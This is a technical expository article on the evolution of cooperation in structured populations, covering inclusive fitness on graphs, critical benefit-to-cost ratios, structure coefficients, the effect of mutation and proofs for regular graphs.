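Because the graph is bi-transitive, some symmetry swaps i and k. This symmetry turns one sum into the other, term by term, so the two sums are equal. Equivalently, the matrices of dispersal weights and identities commute. Each sum therefore equals G(i,k)/(1 − μ), which is G(i,k) + μ to first order in μ, because every G is close to 1.

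The result is easier to use if we write G(i,k) = 1 − μL(i,k). L(i,k) is then the expected number of births on the two lines of descent since their last common ancestor, and it serves as a distance between relatives. Averaging over the neighbours j of k, weighted by d(k,j), the equation becomes

average of L(i,j) = L(i,k) − 1, if k is not i.

So the neighbours of k are, on average, one birth closer to i than k is. The exception is i itself, which has distance 0 and whose neighbours cannot be closer than that. To find their average distance, add up the equation over all k other than i. Every L(i,j) appears once on the left, apart from the share that belongs to the missing case k = i, and once on the right, where N − 1 ones are subtracted. The missing share must therefore be N − 1:

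average of L(i,j) = N − 1, if k is i.

On the Petersen graph, an individual is at distance 9 from each of its three neighbours. Each neighbour is connected to the individual, at distance 0, and to two of the individual's six non-neighbours. These three distances must average 8, so the two non-neighbours are at distance 12, and by symmetry so are the other four.

### Who loses a place when i helps k

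Since the population size is constant, whatever one individual gains another loses. If an act by individual i moves a place from y to x, its value to i is proportional to L(i,y) − L(i,x), which is positive if x is more closely related to i than y is. The update rule determines which individuals gain and lose places.

Under birth-death updating, a benefit b makes k more likely to reproduce, and its offspring takes the place of a random neighbour of k. These neighbours are on average one birth closer to i than k is, so the benefit has the value −b. The cost c makes i less likely to reproduce, which spares i's neighbours, and they are at distance N − 1 on average. Leaving out a common factor, the inclusive fitness effect is

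−b − c(N − 1).

This is negative for all positive b and c, does not depend on the graph or the choice of partners, and equals the result for the complete graph. If k is a neighbour of i, k's extra offspring can displace i itself, and that possibility is enough to cancel the value of the help. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) extends the result to every isothermal graph, though birth-death updating can support cooperation on some weighted graphs that are not isothermal.

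Under death-birth updating, k's extra fecundity only helps when one of its neighbours, h, dies. Any place k gains then comes at the expense of h's other neighbours, so the loser is the individual reached by two random steps from k. (If the steps lead back to k, nothing changes.) The first step, from k to h, lowers the average distance from i by 1. The second step lowers it by 1 again unless h is i, in which case the distance rises from 0 to N − 1, which is N more than a fall of 1. Since h is i with probability d(k,i), the loser is on average N·d(k,i) − 2 births further from i than k is.

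For the cost, the two steps start at i. They raise the distance to N − 1 and then lower it by 1, giving N − 2. The inclusive fitness effect is therefore

b(N·d − 2) − c(N − 2),

where d is now the average dispersal weight between an individual and its partners.

The Petersen graph illustrates the terms. Suppose a cooperator helps a neighbour. The help matters only when one of the recipient's three neighbours dies. One third of the time, the dead individual is the cooperator itself, and the contestants for its place are all at distance 9, so it makes no difference which of them wins. Two thirds of the time, the dead individual is at distance 12, and the contestants are the recipient, at distance 9, and two others at distance 12. Their average distance is 11, so the recipient's success is worth 2, and the benefit has the value (2/3) × 2b = 4b/3. The cost c matters when a neighbour of the cooperator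 dies. The contestants are then the cooperator, at distance 0, and two individuals at distance 12. Their average distance is 8, so the cost has the value 8c. Cooperation is favoured when 4b/3 > 8c, which is b/c > 6.

### The critical ratio

If individuals play with the same k neighbours with whom they exchange offspring, d = 1/k and the condition is

b/c > k(N−2)/(N−2k), provided N > 2k.

For large N, the condition approaches the b/c > k of pair approximation, and for k = 2 it is Ohtsuki and Nowak's exact formula for the cycle. Among graphs with the required symmetry, it depends only on N and k. The Petersen graph, for example, has the same critical ratio, 6, as the pentagonal prism, which is two pentagons joined by five spokes.

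| Graph | N | k | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 10 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Petersen graph | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ring, each node joined to its two nearest on either side | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Two groups of five, each node joined to all of the other group | 10 | 5 | infinite |
| Complete graph | 10 | 9 | −9 |
| Two 18-cycles, joined node to node | 36 | 3 | 3.4 |

With N = 10, each extra neighbour makes cooperation much harder, and from k = 5 it is impossible. The graph of two groups shows why. A cooperator helps all five members of the other group. When someone in its own group dies, those five compete for the place, and all of them have received the same help. When someone in the other group dies, the cooperator competes only with members of its own group, none of whom it has helped. Its help therefore never affects the outcome, but the cost lowers its own chances whenever it competes. More generally,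 on a graph with N ≤ 2k each cooperator helps at least half the population, and the individuals it helps are, on average, at least as distant from it as their rivals are. On the complete graph the rivals are closer, because they include the cooperator itself, so selection can favour only spite.

In the version with separate interaction and dispersal weights, the dispersal weights from i to all N nodes add up to 1, so they average 1/N. Selection can favor helping only if the weight to a partner is more than twice that average. Suppose 12 individuals live on three islands of four, and each plays with the others on its island. If 90% of offspring stay on the island, the weight d to each partner is 0.3 and the critical ratio is 6.25. If offspring spread evenly over all the other places, d is 1/11 and the ratio is −11, as on a complete graph of 12 nodes.

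Taylor and colleagues also applied the formulas to competitiveness among individuals who share an island's resources. A more competitive individual gets a larger share, but the total shrinks as average competitiveness rises. If the total is 1 minus that average, competitiveness on the three islands above evolves to about 0.82 under birth-death updating and 0.63 under death-birth updating. Competitiveness evolves to a lower level where restraint benefits relatives.

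### The simulation, and the assumptions

Taylor and colleagues tested the formula on bi-transitive graphs with k = 3 and between 6 and 20 nodes. For each combination of N and b/c, they placed one cooperator on a random node and ran death-birth updating until one type had taken over, repeating this 10,000 times. The cost was fixed at 0.1 and b/c ranged from 1 to 10, so the benefit could be as large as an individual's baseline fecundity. They checked whether the 95% confidence interval for the fixation probability lay above 1/N, lay below it or contained it.

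The formula gives no finite critical benefit-to-cost ratio for 6 nodes, 9 for 8 nodes, 6 for 10 nodes and 3.86 for 20. The simulated fixation probabilities rose from below 1/N to above it at about these ratios, which supports the formula well beyond the weak-selection limit in which Taylor, Day and Wild derived it. With 10,000 runs, however, a probability near 0.1 has a standard error of 0.003, so the simulation could not locate the threshold precisely.

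The derivation requires small, additive effects. In a game between two strategies, additivity means equal gains from switching, as in the donation game. The derivation also requires symmetric dispersal weights, because it treats i's offspring as just as likely to replace k as k's offspring are to replace i.

The result holds under weaker conditions than bi-transitivity. Taylor and colleagues noticed that their formulas hold on the weighted graph of two triangles, which is not bi-transitive. Grafen and Archetti, in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* (2008), replaced the condition with vertex-transitivity and symmetric dispersal weights. Chen later proved that regularity alone is enough for unweighted graphs.

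### Why one death at a time makes a difference

The 1992 models rule out altruism, but death-birth updating on a graph permits it, although in both cases neighbours are relatives and competitors. Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter (2007), in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*, traced the difference to overlapping generations. They derived the death-birth condition independently, by inclusive fitness methods, and then varied the share of adults who survive each step. For a very long ring the condition becomes

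b/c > 1 + 1/√s,

where s is now the probability that an adult survives. If nearly everybody survives, the ratio is 2, the value for the cycle under death-birth updating. At a survival probability of one quarter it is 3, and it grows without limit as survival falls to zero, where Taylor's cancellation returns. Adults who survive live next to their own offspring and play with them, which makes neighbours more closely related.

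The distances L show why the cancellation is exact. If everyone dies at once, both lines of descent go back one step in each generation. The equilibrium equation then compares k with individuals two steps away, the same individuals that k's extra offspring displace. The inclusive fitness effect is again −b − c(N−1), apart from a factor of 2. If one individual dies at a time, only one line moves back at each birth, so the equation compares k with individuals one step away. Birth-death updating also displaces individuals one step away, so the benefit still cancels. Death-birth updating displaces individuals two steps away, so the term N·d remains. Grafen and Archetti describe this in terms of "circles of compensation", which measure how far from an individual the effects of extra competition reach. On the circle they call balancing, local dispersal slows selection on altruism but does not change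 its direction.

Lehmann and colleagues allowed for offspring that stay at home and compete for their parent's own place, which turns death-birth updating into imitation. For a regular graph their inequality then gives

b/c > [(k+2)N − 2(k+1)] / [N − 2(k+1)], provided N > 2(k+1).

This also agrees with pair approximation for large N and with the exact result for the ring when k = 2. On the Petersen graph, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 21, compared with 6 under death-birth updating.

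They also considered harmful behaviour. Relatedness, measured against the population average, must average zero, so an individual with some positive relatives also has negative ones. Under death-birth updating, an individual should help those to whom its offspring disperse with a weight above 2/N and harm everyone else, if the cost of harming is low enough. On the Petersen graph, selection would favour harming a non-neighbour at a cost of 1 if the harm exceeded 4.

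### Whether this is kin selection

Ohtsuki and colleagues had offered b/c > k as a rule that resembles Hamilton's. Lehmann and colleagues replied that it is an instance of the same theory and not a new pathway to cooperation. In their account, kin selection operates whenever individuals interact with others who are more likely than a random member of the population to have inherited the same strategy from a common ancestor. This is unavoidable on a graph because offspring settle next to their parents.

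Grafen (2007), in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, agreed, but rejected the comparison of 1/k with relatedness. He worked out the cycle in full. The relatedness between two individuals m places apart is

1 − 6m(N−m)/(N²−1).

The relatedness between immediate neighbours is (N−5)/(N+1), which approaches 1 as the cycle grows, while 1/k remains one half. The table gives relatedness on a ten-node cycle and the effect of one cooperator on each individual's fitness, in units of 1/N, when the cooperator gives b to each neighbour and pays 2c in total.

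| Distance from the cooperator | Relatedness | Effect, death-birth | Effect, birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (itself) | 1 | −c | −b − 2c |
| 1 | 0.455 | b/4 | b + c |
| 2 | 0.030 | c/2 | −b/2 |
| 3 | −0.273 | −b/4 | 0 |

There are two individuals at each distance from 1 to 3, and each column of effects sums to zero over the population. Multiplying the effects by relatedness and adding gives 0.364b − 0.970c for death-birth updating, which is positive when b/c exceeds 2.67, the exact threshold. For birth-death updating it gives −0.121b − 1.091c. According to Grafen, the rule for long cycles has a factor of 2 because half of a neighbour's contests are for the cooperator's own place, where both contestants have had the same help.

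The Petersen graph shows the difference between the two uses of b and c even more clearly. The relatedness between neighbours, measured against the population average, is 1/11 under all three update rules. The critical ratio is nevertheless 6 under death-birth updating and 21 under imitation, and no positive ratio suffices under birth-death updating. Putting the game's b and c straight into Hamilton's rule would give 11 in every case. The rule requires costs and benefits measured in numbers of descendants, including the descendants that others lose. Lehmann and colleagues also warn against assuming that it applies to whatever parameters a modeller has labelled r, b and c.

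Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, cited this gap as a reason to abandon inclusive fitness theory. Their main subject was eusociality, in which colonies of insects and other animals are divided into breeders and helpers, but they based their case partly on games in structured populations. They argued that inclusive fitness requires weak selection, pairwise and additive interactions, and special population structures. Where it applies, it yields the same condition as a direct calculation of natural selection, so they called it "just another way of accounting". Models of cooperation often produce a condition of the form "something > c/b", but the "something" is usually not relatedness, even on the cycle.

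They also pointed out that relatedness alone does not determine whether cooperation can succeed, as the graphs above show. Neighbours on the Petersen graph are equally related under birth-death and death-birth updating, but cooperation can succeed only under death-birth. Two individuals on a long cycle may have a relatedness close to 1, while on a complete graph it is slightly negative, yet birth-death updating disfavours cooperation equally on both. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, a later review, states that individuals must be more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule gives the correct condition if one measures relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population.

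Critics answered the 2010 paper in five letters to *Nature*. In one, Abbot and colleagues argued that biologists had tested inclusive fitness theory in many settings. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011), in *Nowak et al. reply*, denied that anyone had calculated inclusive fitness exactly for an animal population and checked the result against data. They accepted that relatedness matters, as one aspect of population structure. They objected that the costs and benefits in the more general versions of Hamilton's rule describe the whole system rather than the individual's behaviour.

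The dispute over inclusive fitness concerns what the calculation explains and how widely it applies, and does not affect the critical ratios for the donation game under weak selection. The history of this problem favours the theory's defenders on explanation. Nowak and colleagues say that inclusive fitness adds no insight, but it produced the exact condition for finite graphs when direct calculation had solved only the cycle and the complete graph, and it explains why the order of birth and death matters. They themselves count the 2007 result among the theory's important findings, though they dismiss the paper by Lehmann and colleagues as a rederivation of known cases. Nowak and colleagues have the stronger case on how widely the theory applies, at least for graphs. The later extensions to every regular graph, and then to any weighted graph, came from the study of random walks and do not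 need the concept of relatedness.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes to settle the continuing argument with a family of nested rules, each suited to a different way in which fitness can depend on one's own behaviour and that of others. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes this as part of an emerging framework for nonlinear interactions, which the additive method of 2007 does not cover. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* defends the older theory against a separate group of critics, Fromhage and colleagues, who hold that it fails to predict how organisms behave.

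## 2009 to 2012: other two-strategy games, and mutation

All the critical ratios so far belong to one game. In the donation game a cooperator's help is worth the same whoever receives it, and many contests between two strategies are not like that. A general game between strategies A and B has four payoffs:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | a | b |
| **B** | c | d |

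In this section, b and c are entries of this table, not the benefit and cost of the donation game, which are written out in words. The exception is (b/c)*, which still denotes the critical benefit-to-cost ratio. The donation game is the case a = benefit − cost, b = −cost, c = benefit and d = 0.

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy Selection in Structured Populations*, proved that for a wide range of populations weak selection favours A over B exactly when

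σa + b > c + σd.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population's structure and size, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. If mutations are rare, "favours A over B" means ρA > ρB.

In effect, σ is the weight on encounters between players of the same strategy. In a large unstructured population σ = 1, and A wins if a + b > c + d, meaning that A earns more on average than B against a partner equally likely to play either strategy. Economists call such a strategy risk-dominant.

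### Why one number is enough

The proof has two steps. Payoffs affect fitness only after multiplication by δ, so the first-order part of ρA − ρB must be a sum of multiples of a, b, c and d, with no constant term. Weak selection therefore favours A when

K₁a + K₂b − K₃c − K₄d > 0

for some numbers K₁ to K₄ that do not depend on the game.

Exchanging the names of the two strategies swaps a with d and b with c, and reverses the sign of ρA − ρB. The expression can change sign for every choice of payoffs only if K₁ = K₄ and K₂ = K₃. Dividing by K₂ gives the theorem, with σ = K₁/K₂. The division is valid if K₂ is positive, which means that selection favours A in a game where the only non-zero payoff is b = 1. Tarnita and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases.

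The proof assumes that each update consists of a birth and a death, one with probability proportional to fitness and the other equally likely for everybody. It also assumes that the process treats the two strategies alike apart from their payoffs. Death-birth updating satisfies both assumptions. Birth-death updating on a graph violates the first, because an individual's risk of death depends on its neighbours' payoffs, but Tarnita and colleagues report that the inequality still holds there when mutations are rare.

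The argument does not require a regular graph. For games with a = 1 and d = 0, the theorem predicts that the boundary between success and failure is the straight line c = b + σ. Simulations of these games on a random graph of ten nodes, with two neighbours on average, fitted such a line with σ = 1.636. The population does not have to be on a graph either. If individuals play only with those who share some other inherited trait, and that trait varies along one dimension, σ is 1 + √3 in a large population with rare mutation.

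On a star, where one hub is joined to every other node, σ can be far from what the average degree suggests. Under death-birth updating, the outer individuals compete only when the hub dies, and they have all just played the same hub, so only the payoff differences a − c and b − d can matter. By the theorem, these have equal weight, so σ = 1 for every population size and mutation rate, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. A large star has almost the same average degree as a cycle, for which σ approaches 3 as the cycle grows.

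### From σ to the critical ratio

With the payoffs of the donation game, the theorem's condition becomes

(σ − 1) × benefit > (σ + 1) × cost.

For σ above 1 this gives

(b/c)* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), and conversely σ = [(b/c)* + 1]/[(b/c)* − 1].

Any critical ratio for the donation game therefore settles every other two-strategy game on the same structure. The ratio k(N−2)/(N−2k), which Taylor, Day and Wild found for death-birth updating on symmetric graphs, becomes

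σ = [(k+1)N − 4k]/[(k−1)N].

On the complete graph, where k = N − 1, the structure coefficient σ reduces to (N−2)/N. On the Petersen graph, σ = 28/20 = 1.4, so the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is (σ+1)/(σ−1) = 2.4/0.4 = 6.

*Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* explains why the donation game, which has no synergy, can stand in for games that do. Suppose the partner is equally likely to play A or B. Playing A instead of B then costs the player ½(c + d − a − b) on average and benefits the partner by ½(a + c − b − d). With these as the cost and benefit, the condition for the donation game is the theorem's condition for the general game. The synergy, a − b − c + d, is how much more a player gains by switching from B to A when the partner plays A than when the partner plays B. It stays the same when the two strategies exchange names, so it cancels from the comparison between them. Synergy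 still affects whether the strategies can coexist and whether each can resist the other once common, which σ does not determine.

### The efficient outcome and the safe one

In a coordination game each strategy is the best reply to itself. Let a = 2.8, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2. A is the efficient strategy, because everyone is better off if all play A. But B is risk-dominant, since it earns 1.5 on average against a partner equally likely to play either strategy, while A earns 1.4. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes the choice between efficiency and risk dominance as a natural use of σ.

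On the complete graph with ten nodes, σ = 0.8. A scores 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24 and B scores 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, so selection favours B, the safe strategy. On the Petersen graph under death-birth updating, σ = 1.4. A scores 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 and B scores 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 3.8, so selection favours A, the efficient strategy. Players of A mostly meet each other on this graph, so they receive the payoff of 0 less often.

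With b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2, the condition is a > 2 + 1/σ. The table gives this threshold for populations of ten.

| Population and update rule | σ | Critical ratio | A wins the coordination game if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, death-birth | 2.2 | 2.67 | 2.45 |
| Petersen graph, death-birth | 1.4 | 6 | 2.71 |
| Petersen graph, imitation | 1.1 | 21 | 2.91 |
| Two groups of five, death-birth | 1 | infinite | 3 |
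| Petersen graph, birth-death | 0.8 | −9 | 3.25 |
| Complete graph, death-birth | 0.8 | −9 | 3.25 |

For large regular graphs under death-birth updating, *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the threshold for a as (3k+1)/(k+1), which is 2.5 for k = 3. Structure helps the efficient strategy only to a limited extent, because σ stays below 3 on unweighted regular graphs. If a lies between 2 and 2.33, the safe strategy wins on all such graphs.

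### When the two measures of success agree

The theorem compares ρA with ρB. For the donation game, comparing ρA with 1/N gives the same answer, because the game is additive (it has equal gains from switching, a − c = b − d).

Additivity is enough because a defector among cooperators acts like a cooperator among defectors with the signs of benefit and cost reversed. The defector saves the cost and withholds the benefit, and the payoff that everyone otherwise receives has no effect on the competition. The first-order change in fixation probability is a sum of multiples of benefit and cost, so reversing both signs reverses the change. If ρC is 1/N plus some amount, ρD is therefore 1/N minus the same amount, and ρC > 1/N exactly when ρC > ρD.

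The coordination game is not additive, and there the measures part ways. Take a = 2.8 again, on the complete graph of ten nodes under birth-death updating. With i players of A, the payoff advantage of A is (3.8i − 20.8)/9, which is negative until there are six of them. The formula for fixation in an unstructured population gives

ρA ≈ 0.1 − 0.34δ and ρB ≈ 0.1 − 0.16δ.

The fixation probabilities ρA and ρB are both below 1/N, but ρB > ρA, so B is more common in the long run. In games where each strategy does better when rare, both probabilities can exceed 1/N.

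Finding ρA alone is also harder, since σ does not determine it. A player receives the payoff a only when it and its partner both play A, and the calculation depends on how often this happens together with a third individual's type, so it involves three nodes at a time. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (McAvoy and Wakeley, 2020) gives formulas that show why comparing ρA with ρB needs only pairs. Among three individuals of two possible types, either all three pairs match or exactly one does. The matching probabilities of the three pairs therefore add up to 1 + 2P, where P is the probability that all three individuals are alike, so they determine P. If the two strategies are interchangeable under neutral drift, all three individuals play A with probability P/2, and all three play B with the same probability.

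### Mutation

With mutation, each newborn takes its parent's strategy with probability 1 − u, and otherwise takes A or B with equal probability. Neither strategy can then take over permanently, so a strategy counts as successful if its average frequency is above one half, the value without selection.

Comparing fixation probabilities also shows which strategy is more common when mutations are rare, because the population is then nearly always uniform. It leaves the all-B state at a rate proportional to ρA and the all-A state at a rate proportional to ρB, so it spends a share ρA/(ρA + ρB) of the time in the all-A state, which is more than half when ρA > ρB. How rare mutations must be depends on the game. McAvoy and Wakeley point out that if two strategies can coexist for long periods, the largest mutation rate at which this result holds may shrink exponentially with population size.

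The theorem of 2009 covers every mutation rate, but it does not supply σ. Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*, calculated it for graphs that are bi-transitive and on which all neighbours of a node are equivalent. Let q be the probability that two neighbours are identical by descent. Under death-birth updating,

(b/c)* = k(1−u)(1−u−q) / [1−u−q − (k−1)q·u(2−u)].

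The Petersen graph with u = 0.1 shows where this comes from. Let r be the probability of identity for two individuals that are not neighbours. As in the calculation of 2007, going from an individual's relative to that relative's neighbours changes the average identity in a fixed way, here by a factor of 1/(1−u). A neighbour of the individual is joined to the individual itself and to two non-neighbours. A non-neighbour is joined to one neighbour and two non-neighbours. Hence

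(1 + 2r)/3 = q/0.9 and (q + 2r)/3 = r/0.9,

which gives q = 6/11 and r = 9/22.

Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with an individual two random steps away, which is the cooperator itself one third of the time and a non-neighbour two thirds of the time. The rival's average identity with the cooperator is 1/3 + (2/3)(9/22) = 20/33, so the cooperator bears the cost more often than its rival by an amount proportional to 13/33. The cooperator's partners have identity 18/33 with the cooperator, and the rival's partners have identity 16/33 with it on average, so the cooperator's advantage in benefits received is proportional to 2/33. Cooperation succeeds if 2 × benefit > 13 × cost, which means a benefit-to-cost ratio above 6.5.

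For any mutation rate the same steps give

(b/c)* = 3(4−u)/[2(1−u)].

The critical ratio on the Petersen graph is 6 when mutations are rare, 6.05 at u = 0.01 and 10.5 at u = 0.5, and it grows without limit as u approaches 1. Mutation makes a cooperator's neighbours less likely to share its strategy, which reduces the advantage of clustering. Tarnita and colleagues had already seen this effect in simulations of a five-node cycle, where they estimated σ at 1.27 for u = 0.2, compared with 1.4 for rare mutation. The exact formula gives 1.33 for u = 0.2, so their estimate somewhat overstates the decline.

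Mutation raises the critical ratio much more on some large graphs than on others. On an infinite ring, the critical ratio is about 2 + √(8u) for small u, and it rises from 2 to 2.31 as u increases from 0 to 0.01. On an infinite tree with three neighbours per node, which approximates a large random regular graph, it rises only from 3 to 3.09. Two lineages on a ring may take a very long time to meet, so a mutation can occur first even when mutations are rare. On the tree, they either meet soon or, more often, never meet.

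Allen and colleagues checked the thresholds by simulating a 20 × 20 lattice and random regular graphs of 400 nodes with k = 3, at a selection strength of 0.01. The results agreed with the formulas for infinite graphs. Allen and colleagues also proved that cooperation fails on these symmetric graphs under birth-death updating, whatever the mutation rate. On the complete graph, σ is (N−2)/N at every mutation rate.

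The steady rise of the critical ratio with u depends on the graph's symmetry. McAvoy and Wakeley found a method that works for any graph, and on irregular graphs the effect of mutation need not be monotonic. In their examples, producers of a social good compete with non-producers, and the mutation rate could change how strongly selection favours producers and even whether it favours them. Their method also covers games whose payoffs depend on the players' positions on the graph, as when a producer divides a fixed benefit among its neighbours, but a single σ is not enough for these games.

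The main computation is finding, for every pair of nodes, the probability that their occupants have the same strategy under neutral drift. Solving the equations directly takes on the order of N⁶ operations. McAvoy (2026), in *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time*, reduced this to order N⁴ by using the structure of the equations. A closely related calculation without mutation took about three minutes on a laptop for a social network of 2,312 people.

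## 2011 to 2013: Chen's proof for every regular graph

By 2010 the rule b/c > k had been derived and simulated, and an exact counterpart was known for symmetric graphs, but nobody had proved the rule for regular graphs in general. Ohtsuki and colleagues had not bounded the error of pair approximation, and the exact results for the cycle and for symmetric graphs relied on special features of those graphs. A large random regular graph with three or more neighbours per node, a kind that Ohtsuki and colleagues used in their simulations, almost always has no symmetry.

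The missing proofs came from probability theory and treat a game under weak selection as a slightly perturbed voter model. Cox, Durrett and Perkins proved the rule on infinite lattices in *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (2011). Yu-Ting Chen proved a version for every finite regular graph, with the exact correction for population size, in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2013).

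### Infinite lattices

The simplest case Cox and colleagues cover is the lattice of points with whole-number coordinates in d ≥ 3 dimensions. Each point has 2d nearest neighbours, so k = 6 in three dimensions. Updating is death-birth, and selection has strength w.

An infinite population has no fixation probability to compare with 1/N, so Cox and colleagues define success differently. Cooperators take over if, from any start with infinitely many cooperators, every finite region eventually contains only cooperators and stays that way, with probability 1. They proved that, for small enough w, cooperators take over if b/c > k and defectors take over if b/c < k. This certainty on the infinite lattice requires the favoured type to start with infinitely many members. On a finite graph, a single favoured cooperator still usually fails to take over, because its chance of fixation is only slightly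 above 1/N.

The proof traces ancestries backwards in time. Under neutral drift, each individual copied its type from a random neighbour, which had copied it from a neighbour of its own, and so on, so each ancestral line is a random walk. Two lines move independently until they reach the same node, and coincide from then on. Two individuals have the same type if their lines have met. Otherwise their types come from two different founders.

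The restriction to three or more dimensions is there because two random walks always meet eventually in one or two dimensions, so neutral drift produces ever larger clusters of one type, as *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection* (2015) explains. In three or more dimensions the walks may never meet, and both types persist side by side. If a share u of the population cooperates, the chance that one given node holds a cooperator and another a defector settles at u(1−u) times the probability that random walks started from the two nodes never meet. For neighbours on the three-dimensional lattice, that probability is about 0.66.

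Selection then changes u slowly. To find the direction, choose two neighbours of an empty node at random and suppose the first one cooperates. It pays c, which puts it at a disadvantage if the second, its rival for the place, defects. The rival is two random steps away. The cooperator's own partner is one step away from it, and the rival's partner is three steps away. If pⱼ is the probability that lines starting j random steps apart never meet, the cooperator's average lead is proportional to

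b(p₃ − p₁) − cp₂.

Two lines on neighbouring nodes cannot meet until one of them takes a step, which puts them two random steps apart, so p₁ = p₂. If two lines start two random steps apart, there are two cases. With probability 1/k the second step led back to the start, and the lines have already met. Otherwise they cannot meet until one of them takes another step. The average p₃ covers all walks of three steps, including those that began with a return, which end on a neighbouring node. Hence p₃ = p₂ + p₁/k. Writing p for p₁, the lead becomes

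(b/k − c)p.

Pair approximation gave the same factor, b/k − c. The factor is exact on these lattices for small w, although they contain loops.

Cox and colleagues show that, over distances of order 1/√w and times of order 1/w, the local share of cooperators, u, follows a reaction-diffusion equation, in which cooperators spread by diffusion and also increase or decrease locally. With accumulated payoffs, the local growth is p(b − kc)u(1−u), so cooperators increase everywhere if b > kc. This equation is not enough to prove that the last defectors disappear, because a very small share is not zero. Cox and colleagues therefore also show that the few remaining defectors in a large region soon die out and that the cleared region keeps growing.

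*Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients* (Durrett, 2014) extended the method to all two-strategy games. Under death-birth updating the structure coefficient is σ = (κ+1)/(κ−1), where κ is the "effective number of neighbours". If the neighbours' weights add up to 1, κ is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, so κ = k when all neighbours count equally. Suppose that in three dimensions the 6 nearest neighbours equally share a weight of 0.9 and the 12 next-nearest equally share the remaining 0.1. Each individual then has 18 neighbours, but κ, which is also the critical ratio, is only 7.4.

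Durrett calls selection in these results "small" rather than "weak", because weak selection usually means that w is at most of order 1/N, and here N is infinite.

### The game as a disturbed voter model

Chen considered any connected, unweighted graph of N nodes in which each node has k neighbours. A node's payoff π is summed over all its neighbours and its fitness is 1 − w + wπ, so Chen's w corresponds to δ/k when payoffs are averaged.

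Suppose an individual dies under death-birth updating, and a share f of its neighbours cooperate. A cooperator's offspring fills the place with probability

f + w × f(1−f) × (mean payoff of the cooperating neighbours − mean payoff of the defecting ones),

apart from terms of order w². The first term alone is the voter model. In the earlier example on the Petersen graph with b = 6 and c = 1, one of the three neighbours cooperated and earned a total of 3, while the two defectors earned nothing. The formula gives 1/3 + 2w/3. The value δ = 0.01 used there corresponds to w = 0.0033, and the probability is again 0.3355.

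A voter-model perturbation is a process in which uniform populations stay uniform and the rates of change are those of the voter model, plus w times a bounded function of the configuration, plus a remainder of order w². Chen showed that death-birth and imitation updating are both voter-model perturbations on regular graphs.

Such processes are hard to analyse by the usual method, which compares two populations and shows that the one that starts with more cooperators continues to have more. This method fails for the donation game because an extra cooperator raises the payoffs of neighbouring defectors and can help them spread. Chen's expansion does not require this comparison.

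### Reducing selection to an integral over neutral drift

The first-order formula for ρC relies on an informal argument that weak selection only slightly changes the time spent in each configuration. But the process can last arbitrarily long, so a proof must show that these slight changes do not add up to a large one.

Chen writes the probability of each step under selection as its neutral probability plus a correction of order w. The probability of a whole history is the product of these sums. Expanding the product gives a sum of terms, each with corrections at certain steps and neutral probabilities at the others.

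The term without corrections gives the neutral fixation probability. A term with one correction describes selection acting at a single moment, with neutral drift before and after. Drift does not change the expected share of cooperators on a regular graph, so selection's effect on that share carries over unchanged to the expected final share, which is the fixation probability. Terms with two or more corrections are of order w² or smaller.

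The sum still runs over infinitely many possible times for the corrections. Here Chen uses the fact that neutral drift ends quickly enough. The probability that the population is still mixed after t steps is at most a constant times rᵗ, for some r below 1, and a correction has no effect once the population is uniform. The series therefore converges if w is small enough, and

ρ(w) = ρ(0) + w × ∫ E[D(t)] dt + O(w²).

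The integral runs over all times t ≥ 0. D(t) is the average over all nodes of the term that w multiplies in the formula for filling a place, so it measures the push towards cooperation at time t. E is the expected value under neutral drift, and O(w²) is an error of at most a constant times w². The formula holds for any starting arrangement.

According to Chen and colleagues, other researchers had already used first-order expansions to study fixation probabilities, and Chen found this proof independently. McAvoy and Allen later obtained an expansion for a much wider class of processes, including those in which several individuals die at once.

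### From the integral to meeting times

The next step is to trace lines of descent backwards, as on the infinite lattice. Suppose n cooperators start on random nodes. If the lines from two individuals have not met by the time they reach the start, they end on two different nodes. The first of these holds a cooperator and the second a defector with probability

n(N−n)/[N(N−1)].

If the lines have met, the two individuals have the same type. Integrated over time, the chance that the two individuals differ in this way becomes this factor multiplied by the expected time until their lines meet. Meeting times thus take the place of the probabilities of never meeting. Let Mⱼ be the average meeting time for two lines that start j random steps apart. The coefficient of w in the fixation probability is

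k × n(N−n)/[N(N−1)] × [b(M₃ − M₁) − cM₂].

Each node updates once per unit of time on average, so one of the two lines takes a step every half unit. The argument that linked p₁, p₂ and p₃ now gives

M₁ = M₂ + ½ and M₃ = M₂ + M₁/k − ½(1 − 1/k).

Chen found the remaining unknown, M₁, using hitting times, the number of steps a single walk needs to reach a given node. On a regular graph a walk spends an equal share of its time on every node, so it returns to its starting node after N steps on average. The first step leads to a neighbour, so the return from there takes N − 1 steps on average. Chen then used the identity that the average time for two lines to meet is half the average time for a single walk to get from one line's node to the other's, which gives M₁ = (N−1)/2.

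This identity requires a random walk to take as long on average from x to y as from y to x. Chen states this for all regular graphs, but it is true on vertex-transitive graphs and false on some other regular graphs. One counterexample has seven nodes. Three of them are each joined to all of the other four, and those four are also joined to one another in two pairs, so every node has four neighbours. A walk from one of the four to a given one of the three takes 6 steps on average, but the reverse takes 6.13.

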